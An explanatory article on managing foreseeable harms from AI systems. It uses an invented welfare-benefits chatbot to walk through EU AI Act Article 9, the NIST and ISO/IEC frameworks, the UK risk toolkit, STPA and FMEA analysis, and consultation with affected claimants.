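# Reducing foreseeable harms from AI systems and assigning responsibility for risks developers cannot control

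## What makes a harm foreseeable and a risk controllable

AI risk management means finding out how an AI system could hurt people and making that harm less frequent or less severe. Most of its vocabulary comes from product safety. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used three public databases to count 9,001 incidents since 2016 in which an AI system directly or indirectly caused harm.

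A developer is anyone who builds or substantially adapts an AI model or system. A harm is foreseeable if a competent developer could have seen it coming, and its risk is controllable if the particular developer involved could have done something about it. Often only one of these is true. A company may know that people will copy its chatbot's answers into official forms but have no say over what happens to the forms. Another company may have full control over a fault that it never thought to look for.

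### An invented example: the benefits assistant

In this made-up example, a five-person team at a software firm licenses a language model (an AI model that produces text) from a larger company. The team adds a library of benefit rules, writes instructions that steer the model's answers, and sells the result as an assistant for questions about welfare benefits. A local council buys the assistant and puts it on its website.

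Residents ask the council's AI system 200,000 questions a year about whether they qualify for help with the rent, which papers to send, and when an appeal is due. Most of the answers are right, but some claimants who act on a wrong answer lose money because they miss a deadline or never apply for a payment the council owed them.

### Harm, cause and risk

Harm is damage to a person, a group, property, an institution or the environment. In the example, the harm is a claimant's lost money and any further damage that results, such as rent arrears. The wrong answer is a cause of the harm, and people who work on product safety use separate terms for causes. *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), an international guide for people who draft safety standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm. The model's tendency to produce fluent false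 statements is a hazard, and a hazardous event occurs when one of those statements reaches a claimant who trusts it.

Many wrong answers harm nobody because the claimant checks with a friend or never acts on them. A team that reduces the number of wrong answers may therefore have done little for claimants. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University similarly argues that, in AI governance generally, companies reduce hazards in whichever component they own, which may not reduce harm overall.

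Definitions of harm vary in breadth, which matters for a benefits assistant. ISO/IEC limit harm to injury, ill health, and damage to property or the environment, so it is unclear whether a claimant's missed payment counts. The *Risk Lexicon* (2021), from the UK's product safety regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards, also includes economic loss and failure to deliver a benefit, which fits this case closely. *AI advice leaves worker $1,230 poorer* (Information Age, 2026) describes an Australian worker who lost money by following faulty AI advice on a legal case. The case was hopeless from the start, so the harm attributable to the advice is the extra expense, not the loss of the claim.

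Likelihood is the chance that a given harm occurs within a stated period or number of uses. The period or number matters because an error that is very rare per question can happen regularly over a year of questions. ISO/IEC break likelihood down into people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For a wrong appeal date, these are how many claimants ask about appeals, how often the date is wrong, and whether a letter from the council corrects it in time.

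Severity is how bad a harm would be if it occurred, including how many people it would affect and whether it could be undone. The same wrong sentence may delay one person's payment by a month and lead another to lose their tenancy. Some people are also less able to cope with an error. ISO/IEC use the term "vulnerable consumer" for someone at greater risk because of age, literacy, health or poor access to safety information, and a council's benefit claimants will include many such people.

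Risk is a possible harm considered together with its likelihood and severity. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses essentially this definition, as does *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies safety engineering to the most capable AI models. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) instead defines a risk as a potential future event "that affects your objectives". The toolkit does have a category for risks to people, but a council working from this definition could still list budget overruns and bad publicity and leave out the claimant's loss, unless it had made correct advice one of its objectives.

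Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would think important. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the filings of the companies involved. The filings covered the type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, and for 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation.

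Some risk always remains, even after all of a team's measures to reduce the likelihood or severity of harm are in place. Standards bodies call this residual risk. Because of it, ISO/IEC advise against using "safe" as a loose adjective, which readers take as a promise that no risk exists.

### Four cases, from known fault to surprise

A harm is foreseeable if a competent developer could have anticipated it from what was known or reasonably discoverable. This working definition is enough to classify most cases, though courts apply their own tests when deciding who pays.

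Suppose a claimant uses the assistant as the council intended, asking when her appeal is due, and gets a date that appears in no regulation. This is a known failure in intended use. *Courts to Companies* (2026), from the trade publication PYMNTS, reports that chatbots fill gaps with invented answers that sound like policy, and that by mid-2026 courts, regulators and insurers were making businesses bear the cost. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), which deals with fabricated material in lawyers' court filings, treats such output as a foreseeable engineering risk because it can follow calculably from a model's design and its input. Even without that technical account, the failure is common enough that anyone selling a chatbot in 2026 should foresee it.

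Suppose the firm's instructions describe the answers as general information, but a claimant enters his wages, rent and savings, asks how much he will get, and signs a lease based on the figure. He has used the system outside its intended purpose, but it was easy to predict that someone waiting for money would do this. The European Commission's text of Article 3 defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from the system's intended purpose and could result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The 2026 amendments did not change this wording, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*.

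Under the same article, intended purpose depends on the provider's sales materials and statements as well as the manual. If the firm's brochure promises that residents will learn exactly what the council owes them, the claimant with the lease was using the assistant as intended. The definition also refers to other systems. A claimant's own AI agent may question the assistant and fill in the form from its replies, so that no human sees the warning about general information.

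Misuse in this sense does not require bad intent. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI models, counts users who unknowingly misuse a system among the sources of unintentional harm. A use can also be foreseeable even if the terms of service ban it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives the example of car makers, who must account for failures that arise from "ordinary abuse" of a vehicle even where a contract or the law forbids it. The definition sets no threshold for "reasonably", so a team must judge what is reasonable to foresee for particular users, and a team that has never met a claimant will judge this badly.

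A harm is foreseeable if the developer could reasonably have found the fault that causes it, even if nobody on the team knew about it. Suppose the assistant handles most questions well but goes wrong whenever a claimant has moved from one benefit to another mid-month. A few dozen test questions written with a benefits adviser would have exposed the pattern, so the resulting harm is foreseeable. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal analysis of fault in AI systems, holds developers to the standard of a prudent expert who understands how a model fails and acts on the warning signs it produces. How much testing is reasonable depends on the stakes, so a tool that affects people's rent needs more testing than one that suggests recipes.

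The last case is harm that nobody could have anticipated. For example, a court might overturn a reading of the benefit rules that every adviser in the country had followed, and apply the new reading to past claims. Claimants who followed the assistant's advice would then have to repay money. No test would have caught this, because the advice was correct when given. But if the assistant still gives the old rule a month after the ruling, any further harm is foreseeable, because the team could easily have discovered the error.

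### The kind of harm and the course it takes

Describing accidents in too much detail can make that last group look larger than it is, because almost any accident looks unforeseeable if the description includes details such as the weather and the names of the people involved.

*ChatGPT gave Inland Fireworks a wrong email address* (Bureau of AI, 2026), an entry on a site that collects AI incidents, describes an Australian company that asked ChatGPT how to challenge a safety regulator's seizure of $80,000 worth of imported fireworks. The company sent its application to the wrong address ChatGPT had given it a day before the deadline, and a commissioner refused to give it more time. Destroying the fireworks will cost the company an estimated $100,000 or more. Although no developer could have predicted that fireworks would be involved, any developer could have predicted that a chatbot would sometimes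 give a wrong address and that somebody would use it just before a deadline.

Predicting the kind of harm is enough because preventive measures address kinds of harm. If the benefits assistant links to the council's contact page and never composes an address itself, this protects every claimant with a deadline, and the team does not need to know who they are or what they are appealing.

When Allmendinger and colleagues matched incidents to earlier warnings, they encountered the same limit, that a warning can cover only the kind of harm that may occur. Tesla had disclosed the risk of accidents involving its driver-assistance features before most of its recorded incidents, but it could not have named the road or the driver in any of them.

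It is harder to decide how broadly to define a kind of harm, and the choice changes the same study's results considerably. When risks were divided into 24 types, half of the 1,901 incidents belonged to a type the company had disclosed neither before the incident nor in its next filing. With seven broad domains the share fell to 42%, and it would be 26% if a warning about any AI harm counted. These figures measure what companies told investors, so they cannot show that half of AI harms are unforeseeable; a company may foresee a harm and judge it immaterial. They do show that a vague enough warning can be counted as predicting nearly any harm. A warning that "the assistant may make mistakes" covers every case above but helps with none of them, while "the assistant may give a wrong appeal deadline" is specific enough to act on.

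### The parties in the supply chain

A supply chain is the sequence of companies from data and model suppliers through product builders to deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their own work or service. The AI Act applies only where a system has some link to the EU, but its role names are useful elsewhere. Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that places a system on the market under its own name, and a "downstream provider" is one that builds a model into its own system.

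| Party in the example | Role in the AI Act | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | The model's behaviour and the timing of updates |
| Software firm | Downstream provider | The rule library, the instructions, the decision to release |
| Council | Deployer | Where the assistant appears, what help staff offer beside it |
| Claimants | Affected persons | Whether they check an answer |
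| Claimants' families | Affected persons | Very little |
| Legislators | None | The benefit rules themselves |

Claimants are not deployers, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use. A longer chain might also have an importer, which brings a foreign company's system into the EU market, or a distributor that resells it. A council may also become a provider, with a provider's duties, if it commissions an assistant and launches it under its own name.

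Companies that provide AI systems appear to know more about the risks than companies that only deploy them. In the filings that Allmendinger and colleagues examined, companies had disclosed the type of risk in advance for 58% of incidents where they provided the system and 24% where they only deployed it. Tesla's unusually high disclosure rate probably raises the first figure. Still, the researchers suggest a plausible reason for the gap: deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products, which miss risks specific to AI, such as a provider changing the system's behaviour without telling them.

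### Three degrees of control

For any given risk, a team can change the outcome, can influence someone who can, or can only watch.

The five-person team can change how the assistant handles deadlines, either by making the software take each date from a checked table or by having the assistant decline the question. The council decides whether a claimant who followed a wrong answer gets a second chance, and the team can only argue for leniency. The model company decides when to replace one version of the model with another, though the team can ask for advance notice. The team has no say in whether the legislature shortens the appeal period, but if it does, someone still has to notice the new rule and update the library. The UK government toolkit similarly recommends repeated risk identification, because model updates and changes in use can bring risks that the first assessment missed.

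A single harm can involve all three degrees. The claimant misses her appeal because the answer was wrong, the council had closed its advice desk, and the law allows few exceptions. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay uses Hurricane Katrina as an example. Attention to the broken levee led to a $14.5 billion flood control system, but depleted public services and other failing infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. A developer that controls one cause of a harm does not control the whole harm, but it should still address that cause.

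*Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2023) suggests that an organisation should take responsibility for a risk task if it has the information or capability to act constructively, could develop that capability, or has substantially more of it than others in the chain. These criteria were meant for companies that build general-purpose models, but they fit the small firm rather well. The team knows more about benefit questions than the model company does and more about the model than the council does, so the team should test the model on those questions, although it neither built the model nor runs the service.

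The same team may be a poor judge of which errors hurt most. A welfare rights adviser would know better, and the Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that people outside the companies that develop AI models often have the expertise needed to prevent harm.

The firm's influence also depends on timing. Before the council signs, the firm can refuse to sell the assistant without a staffed phone line to back it up, but a year into the contract it may only be able to ask for one.

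## How risk management frameworks organise the work

The firm has less influence once the contract is signed, so the order of the work matters. Risk management frameworks set that order, with a decision and a written record at each step. Several bodies publish these frameworks, which differ more in vocabulary and legal force than in their steps.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a report from an AI governance group at Oxford University, finds that most standards share the same core stages: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Monitoring and record-keeping continue throughout these stages.

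### One risk through the cycle

The stages are easiest to follow for a single risk, such as the benefits assistant giving a claimant the wrong appeal deadline. The figures in this example are invented.

The cycle starts with a tolerance, the level of risk the organisation will accept. Senior people should set it before anyone has test results to defend, based on the system's purpose, its likely users and the law. They record it in a short signed statement. Suppose the council expects 10,000 questions a year about appeals and will tolerate one wrong deadline in every 1,000 answers, or ten a year. The UK government calls this limit a risk appetite and wants a department's board to sign it off. It considers defining the limit the hardest part of any risk toolkit.

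To identify risks, the team draws on what its members, the council and outside experts know about how the service could go wrong. The UK toolkit prompts them with questions in nine categories, including some about money, security, whether people can contest an output and what third-party software the system contains. Every risk, even an unlikely one, goes into a risk register with its assessment, owner and planned action. The toolkit includes a workbook for this, but a team can keep using its existing register if people can see and update the same information there.

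In the analysis, the team estimates likelihood and severity from tests, past incidents and expert judgement (the UK toolkit scores each from 1 to 5). Suppose testing finds one wrong deadline in 200 answers, which works out to 50 a year, and a benefits adviser thinks a missed appeal typically costs a claimant several months of payments. The team records both estimates in the register with their evidence, so that later readers can see which was measured and which was a guess.

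Evaluation compares the estimate with the tolerance. The estimate of 50 exceeds the tolerance of 10, so the assistant cannot go live as it is. Someone with the authority to make this decision signs it and records the reason. If the council now prefers to tolerate 50, the register will at least show that the council raised the limit after seeing the result.

The team then treats the risk by making the software take every deadline from a checked table. A new test finds one error in 5,000 answers, or two a year, because the assistant sometimes looks up the wrong benefit. The team now needs to record the measure, the person responsible for it, the new test result and the remaining risk in the register.

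Monitoring covers complaints, usage logs and changes to the model or the law. The UK government suggests carrying out a new assessment for early trial releases, known as alpha and beta, as well as for model updates. Reviewers record each review in a dated note and, if something has changed, return the entry to an earlier step.

Registers are also useful to people outside the team. In *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a draft guide for a US standards agency, Witte (2026) recommends using the registers for individual systems to build a single risk profile for the whole organisation. A council that did this might notice that three services rely on the advice desk it plans to close. The UK government similarly encourages departments to keep a central log of AI risks and share it, which helps the centre of government decide which risks deserve investment.

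### Avoid, limit, transfer or accept

The UK toolkit has four options for treating a risk.

Avoiding a risk means refusing any exposure to it, which usually makes sense when the possible damage and the cost of reducing the risk are both too high. The firm could stop the assistant from handling appeals and send those claimants to staff. This would prevent the software from giving wrong deadlines, but claimants could no longer get correct ones outside working hours.

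Limiting a risk means acting until it falls within an acceptable range, as with the checked table. Most of a development team's work is limiting risks in this way.

Transferring a risk means shifting some or all of the liability and responsibility for it to a third party better placed to manage it. This doesn't always reduce the harm. If a firm's AI system gives benefit claimants the wrong appeal deadlines, the firm could insure itself against compensation claims. The insurer would pay part of the bill, but just as many claimants would miss their appeals. Paying a welfare rights charity to answer appeal questions might reduce that number.

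Accepting a risk means acknowledging it and doing nothing more, which is appropriate when the risk is within tolerance. In the example, though, the council accepts a risk that the claimants bear. Two wrong deadlines a year matter little to a council, but they may cost two households months of income. A register entry marked "accepted" should therefore also include who would suffer the harm.

Ziosi and colleagues do not count transferring or accepting a risk as mitigation, because neither reduces harm in itself. This is right about acceptance and insurance, but seems too strict when a transfer moves the work to someone who does it better.

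The UK government adds that teams often overlook another option, having a clear plan for responding if the harm occurs, even though a quick response can greatly reduce the harm.

### How the main frameworks differ

| Framework | How it arranges the work | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | Four functions: govern, map, measure, manage | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for an organisation-wide management system | Voluntary, with certification by outside auditors |
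| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance on applying the general risk cycle to AI | Voluntary, no certificate |
| UK AI Risk Management Toolkit | Question lists, scores, four treatment options, a workbook | Guidance, mainly for the public sector |
| Frontier safety frameworks | Tests for dangerous capabilities, with safeguards tied to the results | Company commitments, which some laws now require |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | A continuous cycle with an order of preference for measures | Binding on providers of high-risk systems, from 2027 or 2028 |

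The best-known American framework is the *AI Risk Management Framework* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency. Version 1.0 dates from January 2023 and remains current while NIST revises it. The framework groups the work under four headings. "Govern" covers policies, roles and accountability, "map" covers the setting, risk tolerance and the search for possible harms, "measure" covers analysis, and "manage" covers the resulting decisions and actions. NIST warns in *AI RMF Core* (2023) that the actions under these headings are not a checklist and need not happen in order. A firm building a chatbot would also want NIST's July 2024 companion profile on generative AI, which proposes actions for risks particular to that technology.

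The next version of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) may cover fewer subjects. According to the framework's online edition, the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Teams that use the framework as their list of possible harms will then need another source for those subjects. The UK toolkit, by contrast, lists equality law, human rights law and data protection law as the minimum that teams should consider.

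American readers may also find the framework under the heading "super intelligence". In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stay the same for now. NIST updated its topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after the order, but the page still lists the framework under its old name.

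The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published two AI standards in 2023. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation runs its AI work, including leadership, risk assessment, internal audits and the correction of faults. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets them. The certificate covers the management system, not the product, so a certified firm can still sell an AI assistant that gets deadlines wrong. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk, and organisations cannot be certified against it.

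Ziosi and colleagues observe that both standards mainly address narrow AI (systems built for a limited task) and that most of this work predates general-purpose models. They add that ISO's general risk standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good effects. Their own review follows that standard's sequence of steps but gives priority for content to the ISO/IEC safety guide, which is about harm to people.

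Companies that train the most capable models write their own frontier safety frameworks. A typical framework lists dangerous capabilities in advance, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. The company tests new models for these capabilities and promises stronger safeguards if it finds them. These frameworks start from capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, whereas the cycle above starts from a tolerance, which describes how much harm is acceptable. A model that crosses a threshold might pose little risk if its safeguards are good, and a model that stays below every threshold might still hurt many people in ordinary use. Ziosi and colleagues warn more generally that new safety practices for frontier models are often inconsistent with established risk management and may even undermine it.

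These frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California now requires the largest developers to publish one and follow it. The US federal government prefers self-regulation. Leong (2026), in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, reported that technology executives had signed a voluntary framework at the president's invitation. In the EU, providers of general-purpose models can rely on an approved code of practice, but the European Union acknowledged in the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, that such codes have limited legal effect.

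These measures offer little protection to someone with an appeal deadline. The model company's framework addresses catastrophes, and all of its safeguards can work perfectly while the model generates a false deadline. The five-person team therefore still has to run its own risk management cycle.

### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

Article 9 makes the cycle a legal duty for providers of high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use is on a list that includes hiring, education, law enforcement and evaluating people's eligibility for essential public benefits. If the firm sold its assistant to a council in Ireland, a version that only explained the general rules would probably fall outside the list, but one that assessed whether a particular claimant qualified might well fall inside it.

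The current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 9* as of 27 July 2026, requires a provider to continue the risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks in intended use, evaluate them along with the risks of foreseeable misuse, take account of data gathered after the system goes on the market, and adopt measures to manage the risks. Only risks to health, safety or fundamental rights count. A late rent payment is not obviously any of these, although the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights recognises a right to social and housing assistance.

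The drafting is unclear on whether providers must adopt measures against foreseeable misuse or only evaluate it, but the safer reading is that they must adopt measures. The step about adopting measures refers only to risks identified in intended use, so a firm that stopped reading there might conclude that it need only evaluate misuse. However, a later paragraph requires the provider to reduce risks identified and evaluated under all of the steps, as far as this is technically feasible.

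That later paragraph also contains the order of preference:

1. The provider eliminates or reduces the risk through design and development, as far as is technically feasible. For the assistant, this is the checked table of deadlines.
2. Where a risk cannot be eliminated, the provider adds suitable mitigation and control measures. The software could hold back any answer containing a date that is not in the table.
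3. The provider gives deployers the required information and, where appropriate, training. The firm could tell the council which questions the assistant handles badly and show staff how to spot a bad answer.

The order of these measures makes it hard to justify starting with a warning if a design change was feasible, though a team short of time will be tempted to do so because a warning takes the least work. The provider must also consider what knowledge and training it can expect of the deployer, and whether the system is likely to affect children or other vulnerable groups.

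Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The article gives no figure for acceptable risk, and lawyers disagree about whether a provider may weigh the cost of a measure against the harm it would prevent. The rule on testing is firmer because it requires providers of high-risk systems to test them before release, against metrics and probability thresholds the providers have defined before testing.

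Article 9 also limits the risks a provider must address to those it can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's design or development, or by supplying adequate technical information. This is close to a legal definition of a controllable risk. The firm would have to address invented deadlines through the assistant's design. It would also have to explain the assistant's weaknesses, so that a council doesn't leave it unattended because it doesn't know about them. The firm would not have to address a law that allows few late appeals. The claimant still faces that problem, but responsibility for it falls to someone whom Article 9 does not bind.

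### When the EU duties begin

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and, according to the law firm Cooley, a year later for AI built into regulated products. The July amendment moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The European Union explained in the recitals that the technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise the rules were late.

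The amendment also narrowed which products the second date affects. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that AI used in a product only for convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

Systems already on the market get more time. If the firm first sells a high-risk assistant in early 2027, Article 9 will not apply in December of that year unless the firm significantly changes the design afterwards. Because the customer is a public authority, the firm and the council must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. The paragraph in the regulation that sets this deadline deals with systems already on the market, although Cooley's summary lists 2030 as the deadline for all high-risk systems intended for public authorities. A firm that first sells such an assistant to a council in 2028 should therefore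 expect to comply from the start.

### Results and paperwork

It is too early for much direct evidence that any of these frameworks reduces harm from AI. Article 9 does not yet bind anyone, the UK toolkit came out in September 2026, and the NIST framework and both ISO/IEC standards date only from 2023. The case for them rests mostly on experience in older industries. Ziosi and colleagues cite work on safety engineering to support the view that risk management helps prevent serious incidents, and they point to recent proposals that adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation. They also say that use of these methods in frontier AI is still comparatively limited. The analogy has some force, but a supplier's update can replace the model inside an AI system overnight, and reactors do not change that quickly.

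Better evidence that frameworks reduce harm will be hard to collect. Organisations that adopt one early are probably already more careful than others, so a lower rate of harm among them would not prove that the framework caused it. The recorded rate might even rise at first, because organisations that monitor their systems find errors that others miss. A fair comparison would need similar services with and without a framework, and a count of harms that did not depend on the organisations' own records.

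Critics object that frameworks mostly produce paperwork. A team can list its risks, score them, flag the worst ones and still release the same product it would have released anyway. Compliance is also burdensome. The EU's legislators conceded in the July amendment that delays to standards and supervision had made the burden heavier than expected, and they promised smaller companies a simplified documentation form.

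Defenders can reply that a record lets someone check whether the work was done. If the register names an owner and a date for the checked table, and the table does not exist by then, the council can see this and ask why. Without the entry, everyone can assume that somebody else was dealing with it. The frameworks also allow organisations to limit the paperwork. The UK toolkit lets one person hold several roles, and under Article 9 a company can combine the work with risk procedures it already follows under other EU law.

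The reply is convincing only if someone with the power to delay a release reads the register. Ziosi and colleagues identify three types of problem, one of which is poor implementation where people already agree on what to do, and more forms will not fix that. To find out whether a supplier acts on its register, a council could ask it to name one feature that it changed, postponed or dropped because of an entry there.

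## Finding harms before release with the people affected

Someone has to think of a harm and enter it in the register before it can lead to a change in a feature. Developers can identify some harms themselves, using question lists, stories of misuse, records of past incidents and a method from safety engineering. To identify the rest, they need to consult people who claim benefits or help others claim them.

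### Building the first list

Question lists are a good start because they help a team think of risks beyond those it already worries about. The questions in the UK government toolkit are broad, such as how the team will protect vulnerable users. The team has to turn each one into something specific to benefits, ideally a sentence that includes a person, an event and a loss: "A woman asks the assistant how to claim on her own, and the partner she plans to leave reads the conversation on their shared phone."

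Listing affected groups in a grid helps a team notice whom it has left out. *ECHO* (2025), a workshop method for anticipating harm, pairs types of bias with the groups they could affect, and participants choose the harms that might follow from each pair. Its hiring example has separate rows for the individual applicant and the applicant's group. Participants mostly linked the individual with lost opportunities and the group with stereotyping and demeaning treatment. The benefits team could add rows for claimants' children, the council's phone staff and residents who never go online.

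A misuse case briefly describes one foreseeable misuse, including what the person misusing the system wants and who gets hurt. For example, a landlord might enter a tenant's circumstances to see whether she could pay more rent. Someone paid to fill in forms might copy one wrong answer into forty applications. Teams that already practise consequence scanning, a structured discussion of a product's possible effects, can write these cases in the same meeting.

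Incident records show what has gone wrong elsewhere. The team should search public databases by what the system did, not by product type. There may be few records about benefits chatbots, but a search for wrong official information would find the case of the Australian fireworks company that sent its application to a false address. The team can then ask what the same error would do to a claimant. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) gave workshop participants a tool that could bring up related incidents, such as romance fraud involving relationship chatbots. Participants valued these cases for making the risks more concrete.

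Incident databases contain only harms that somebody noticed, connected to AI and reported. A claimant who never learns that she qualified for a payment cannot report that she missed it, so finding no similar incidents in a database is weak evidence that her risk is low.

### From a wrong answer to a lost payment

Safety engineers have two well-established methods for tracing how a system could cause harm. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists each function or step, asks how it could fail, and records the effect, the cause and any check that would detect the failure. The team then scores each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, and multiplies the scores to decide what to fix first.

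System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) has no such scores. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) explains that STPA looks for unsafe states of a whole system, while FMEA looks for unreliable parts. STPA suits the benefits assistant because several organisations handle a claimant's appeal, and she can lose it even if each organisation does its job. The method comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) follows the four steps in the STPA handbook.

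The first step is to name the losses that the analysis should prevent, then the hazards that could lead to them. For the assistant, one loss is that a claimant goes without money the council owes her. One hazard (in STPA, an unsafe state of the system) is that she believes a wrong deadline while her time to appeal runs out. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also recommends starting from the loss, and criticises AI safety work for choosing a hazard in the model first and only then looking for harms it might cause.

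Next, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. The council's benefits office tells the firm about rule changes, and the firm updates the table of deadlines. The assistant gives the claimant a deadline from that table. The claimant then sends her appeal to the benefits office, which accepts or rejects it. Complaints and usage logs should go back to the firm.

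In the third step, the team takes each action and asks what would happen if someone skipped it, did it wrongly or did it at the wrong time.

| Who or what acts | Action | Unsafe versions |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits office | Tells the firm about a new deadline | Sends no notice, or sends it after the change |
| Firm | Updates the table | Changes the entry for the wrong benefit |
| Assistant | Gives the claimant a date | Gives an old date, or gives none and does not refer her to staff |
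| Claimant | Sends her appeal | Meets the assistant's deadline but misses the legal one |

The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe action might happen and how it leads to the loss. Suppose a new rule shortens the appeal period from two months to one. The benefits office changes its letters, but nobody there knows that the firm keeps its own table. A claimant who has lost her letter asks the assistant for the deadline, and it correctly reads the old date from the table. She appeals in the sixth week, the office rejects the appeal as late, and she loses four months of payments. The office doesn't ask where she got the date, so the firm doesn't learn of the error and the next claimant gets the same answer.

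The checked table had stopped the assistant from inventing dates, but in this scenario it gives every claimant the same wrong deadline. More tests of the model would not help. The team could give each entry in the table an expiry date, after which the assistant refers people to staff. The team could also request that the benefits office announce changes in advance and ask people who appeal late where they found their deadline, but it cannot make the office do either.

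The register should therefore record why an error happens as well as what it looks like. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) made this distinction when sorting 178 failures of a language model that reviewed patients' medicines. An experienced clinician then judged how each failure would have affected the patient if nobody had caught it. A benefits adviser could judge the assistant's wrong answers in the same way.

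In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied both FMEA and STPA to text-to-image AI tools. They held workshops with 15 artists, interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated such tools, and analysed three stages of development and use. FMEA identified 22 possible failures in the preparation of training data, 12 of them with clear social or ethical consequences. One was that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words used by particular social groups, which could make the tool less useful to artists from those groups. STPA also identified this problem, and found that the team responsible for ethics might send its filtering requirements to the product team too late.

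Each analysis took the lead researcher 10 to 12 hours, so even a small firm could do one. However, this was a demonstration, so we can't tell from it whether the methods would have made a product safer. The artists contributed most at the first step, when the researchers listed the losses. These included loss of creativity and loss of access to artistic tools, which a group of engineers might have left out.

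### Whom to invite and when

Claimants should likewise help identify the losses the benefits assistant could cause. *Reality Check* (2025) describes an engagement process from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, that begins by identifying the groups an AI system is most likely to harm. For the assistant, these would include people who have already missed a deadline, people who read little English and carers who apply on someone else's behalf. Phone staff should also take part because they know how claimants word their questions, as should charity advisers because they see cases after something has gone wrong.

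There is reason to consult welfare claimants directly rather than let staff or charities speak for them, even though claimants are harder to recruit. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked 3,249 people in the US and UK to choose between ways of deciding welfare claims, including AI systems that were faster than public servants but wrongly rejected more people. About half of the 1,462 British participants claimed Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. On a 100-point scale, claimants were 5.7 points less willing than others to let AI decide.

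Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points, even though the researchers paid for accurate guesses. Claimants guessed non-claimants' answers almost exactly. The researchers found no credible evidence that knowing a claimant or having claimed other benefits improved non-claimants' guesses. The gaps are small, and deciding a claim is a bigger step than answering a question about one. But overestimating claimants' willingness favors a firm with an AI product to sell.

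The firm should hold the first meeting before it decides what the assistant will do, since that is the only time participants can easily keep a feature out. At a second meeting, they can test a prototype with their own questions and made-up personal details. At a third, shortly before release, the firm can show them the test results and the faults it has not fixed.

Participants need enough information to disagree with the developers, including where the rules come from, which questions the assistant gets wrong and what the council hopes to save. They also need time to talk without the developers in the room. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025), which presents a guide for development teams, recommends paying outside participants for their time. A payment may count as income and reduce a claimant's benefits, so the firm should check this before offering any money.

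### Informing, consulting and sharing decisions

Participants also need to know how much power they will have. If the firm only informs them, it tells them what it is building and what faults the system has, but gives them no say. This can still prevent harm, because a claimant who knows that the assistant handles mid-month changes badly can phone the council instead. If the firm consults participants, it asks for their views and then decides alone. If it shares a decision, they have a vote or a veto on a question agreed in advance. For instance, the firm and the council could agree that the assistant will not answer questions about appeals until two claimants and a charity adviser are satisfied with its test answers.

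Amsterdam consulted extensively on Smart Check, an algorithm it developed to help staff choose which welfare applications to investigate. According to the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, the developers presented it in late 2021 to a participation council of up to 15 citizens and representatives of interest groups. They explained its purpose, data and bias tests and answered questions. The council then deliberated and issued formal advice in March 2022.

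It advised the city to stop. The members objected that the algorithm treated age as a sign of possible fraud, which they considered discriminatory, and that it used a great deal of personal data to find a small percentage of irregularities. The developers removed variables that could discriminate but carried on, and the city tested the algorithm on real applications from April to August 2023. The city found fewer false alarms than under the old method but could not determine whether the algorithm discriminated. The Pulitzer Center, summarising a journalistic investigation, says some biases remained in the live test, including one against women.

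An outside researcher then recommended ending the project, and the responsible alderman did so in November 2023, 20 months after the participation council's advice. The city says on its site that citizen participation played a crucial role. Participation did change the algorithm, and the developers could not resolve the council's main worry. But the council, which no longer exists, had no power to prevent the live test, and politicians who did have that power decided to end the project.

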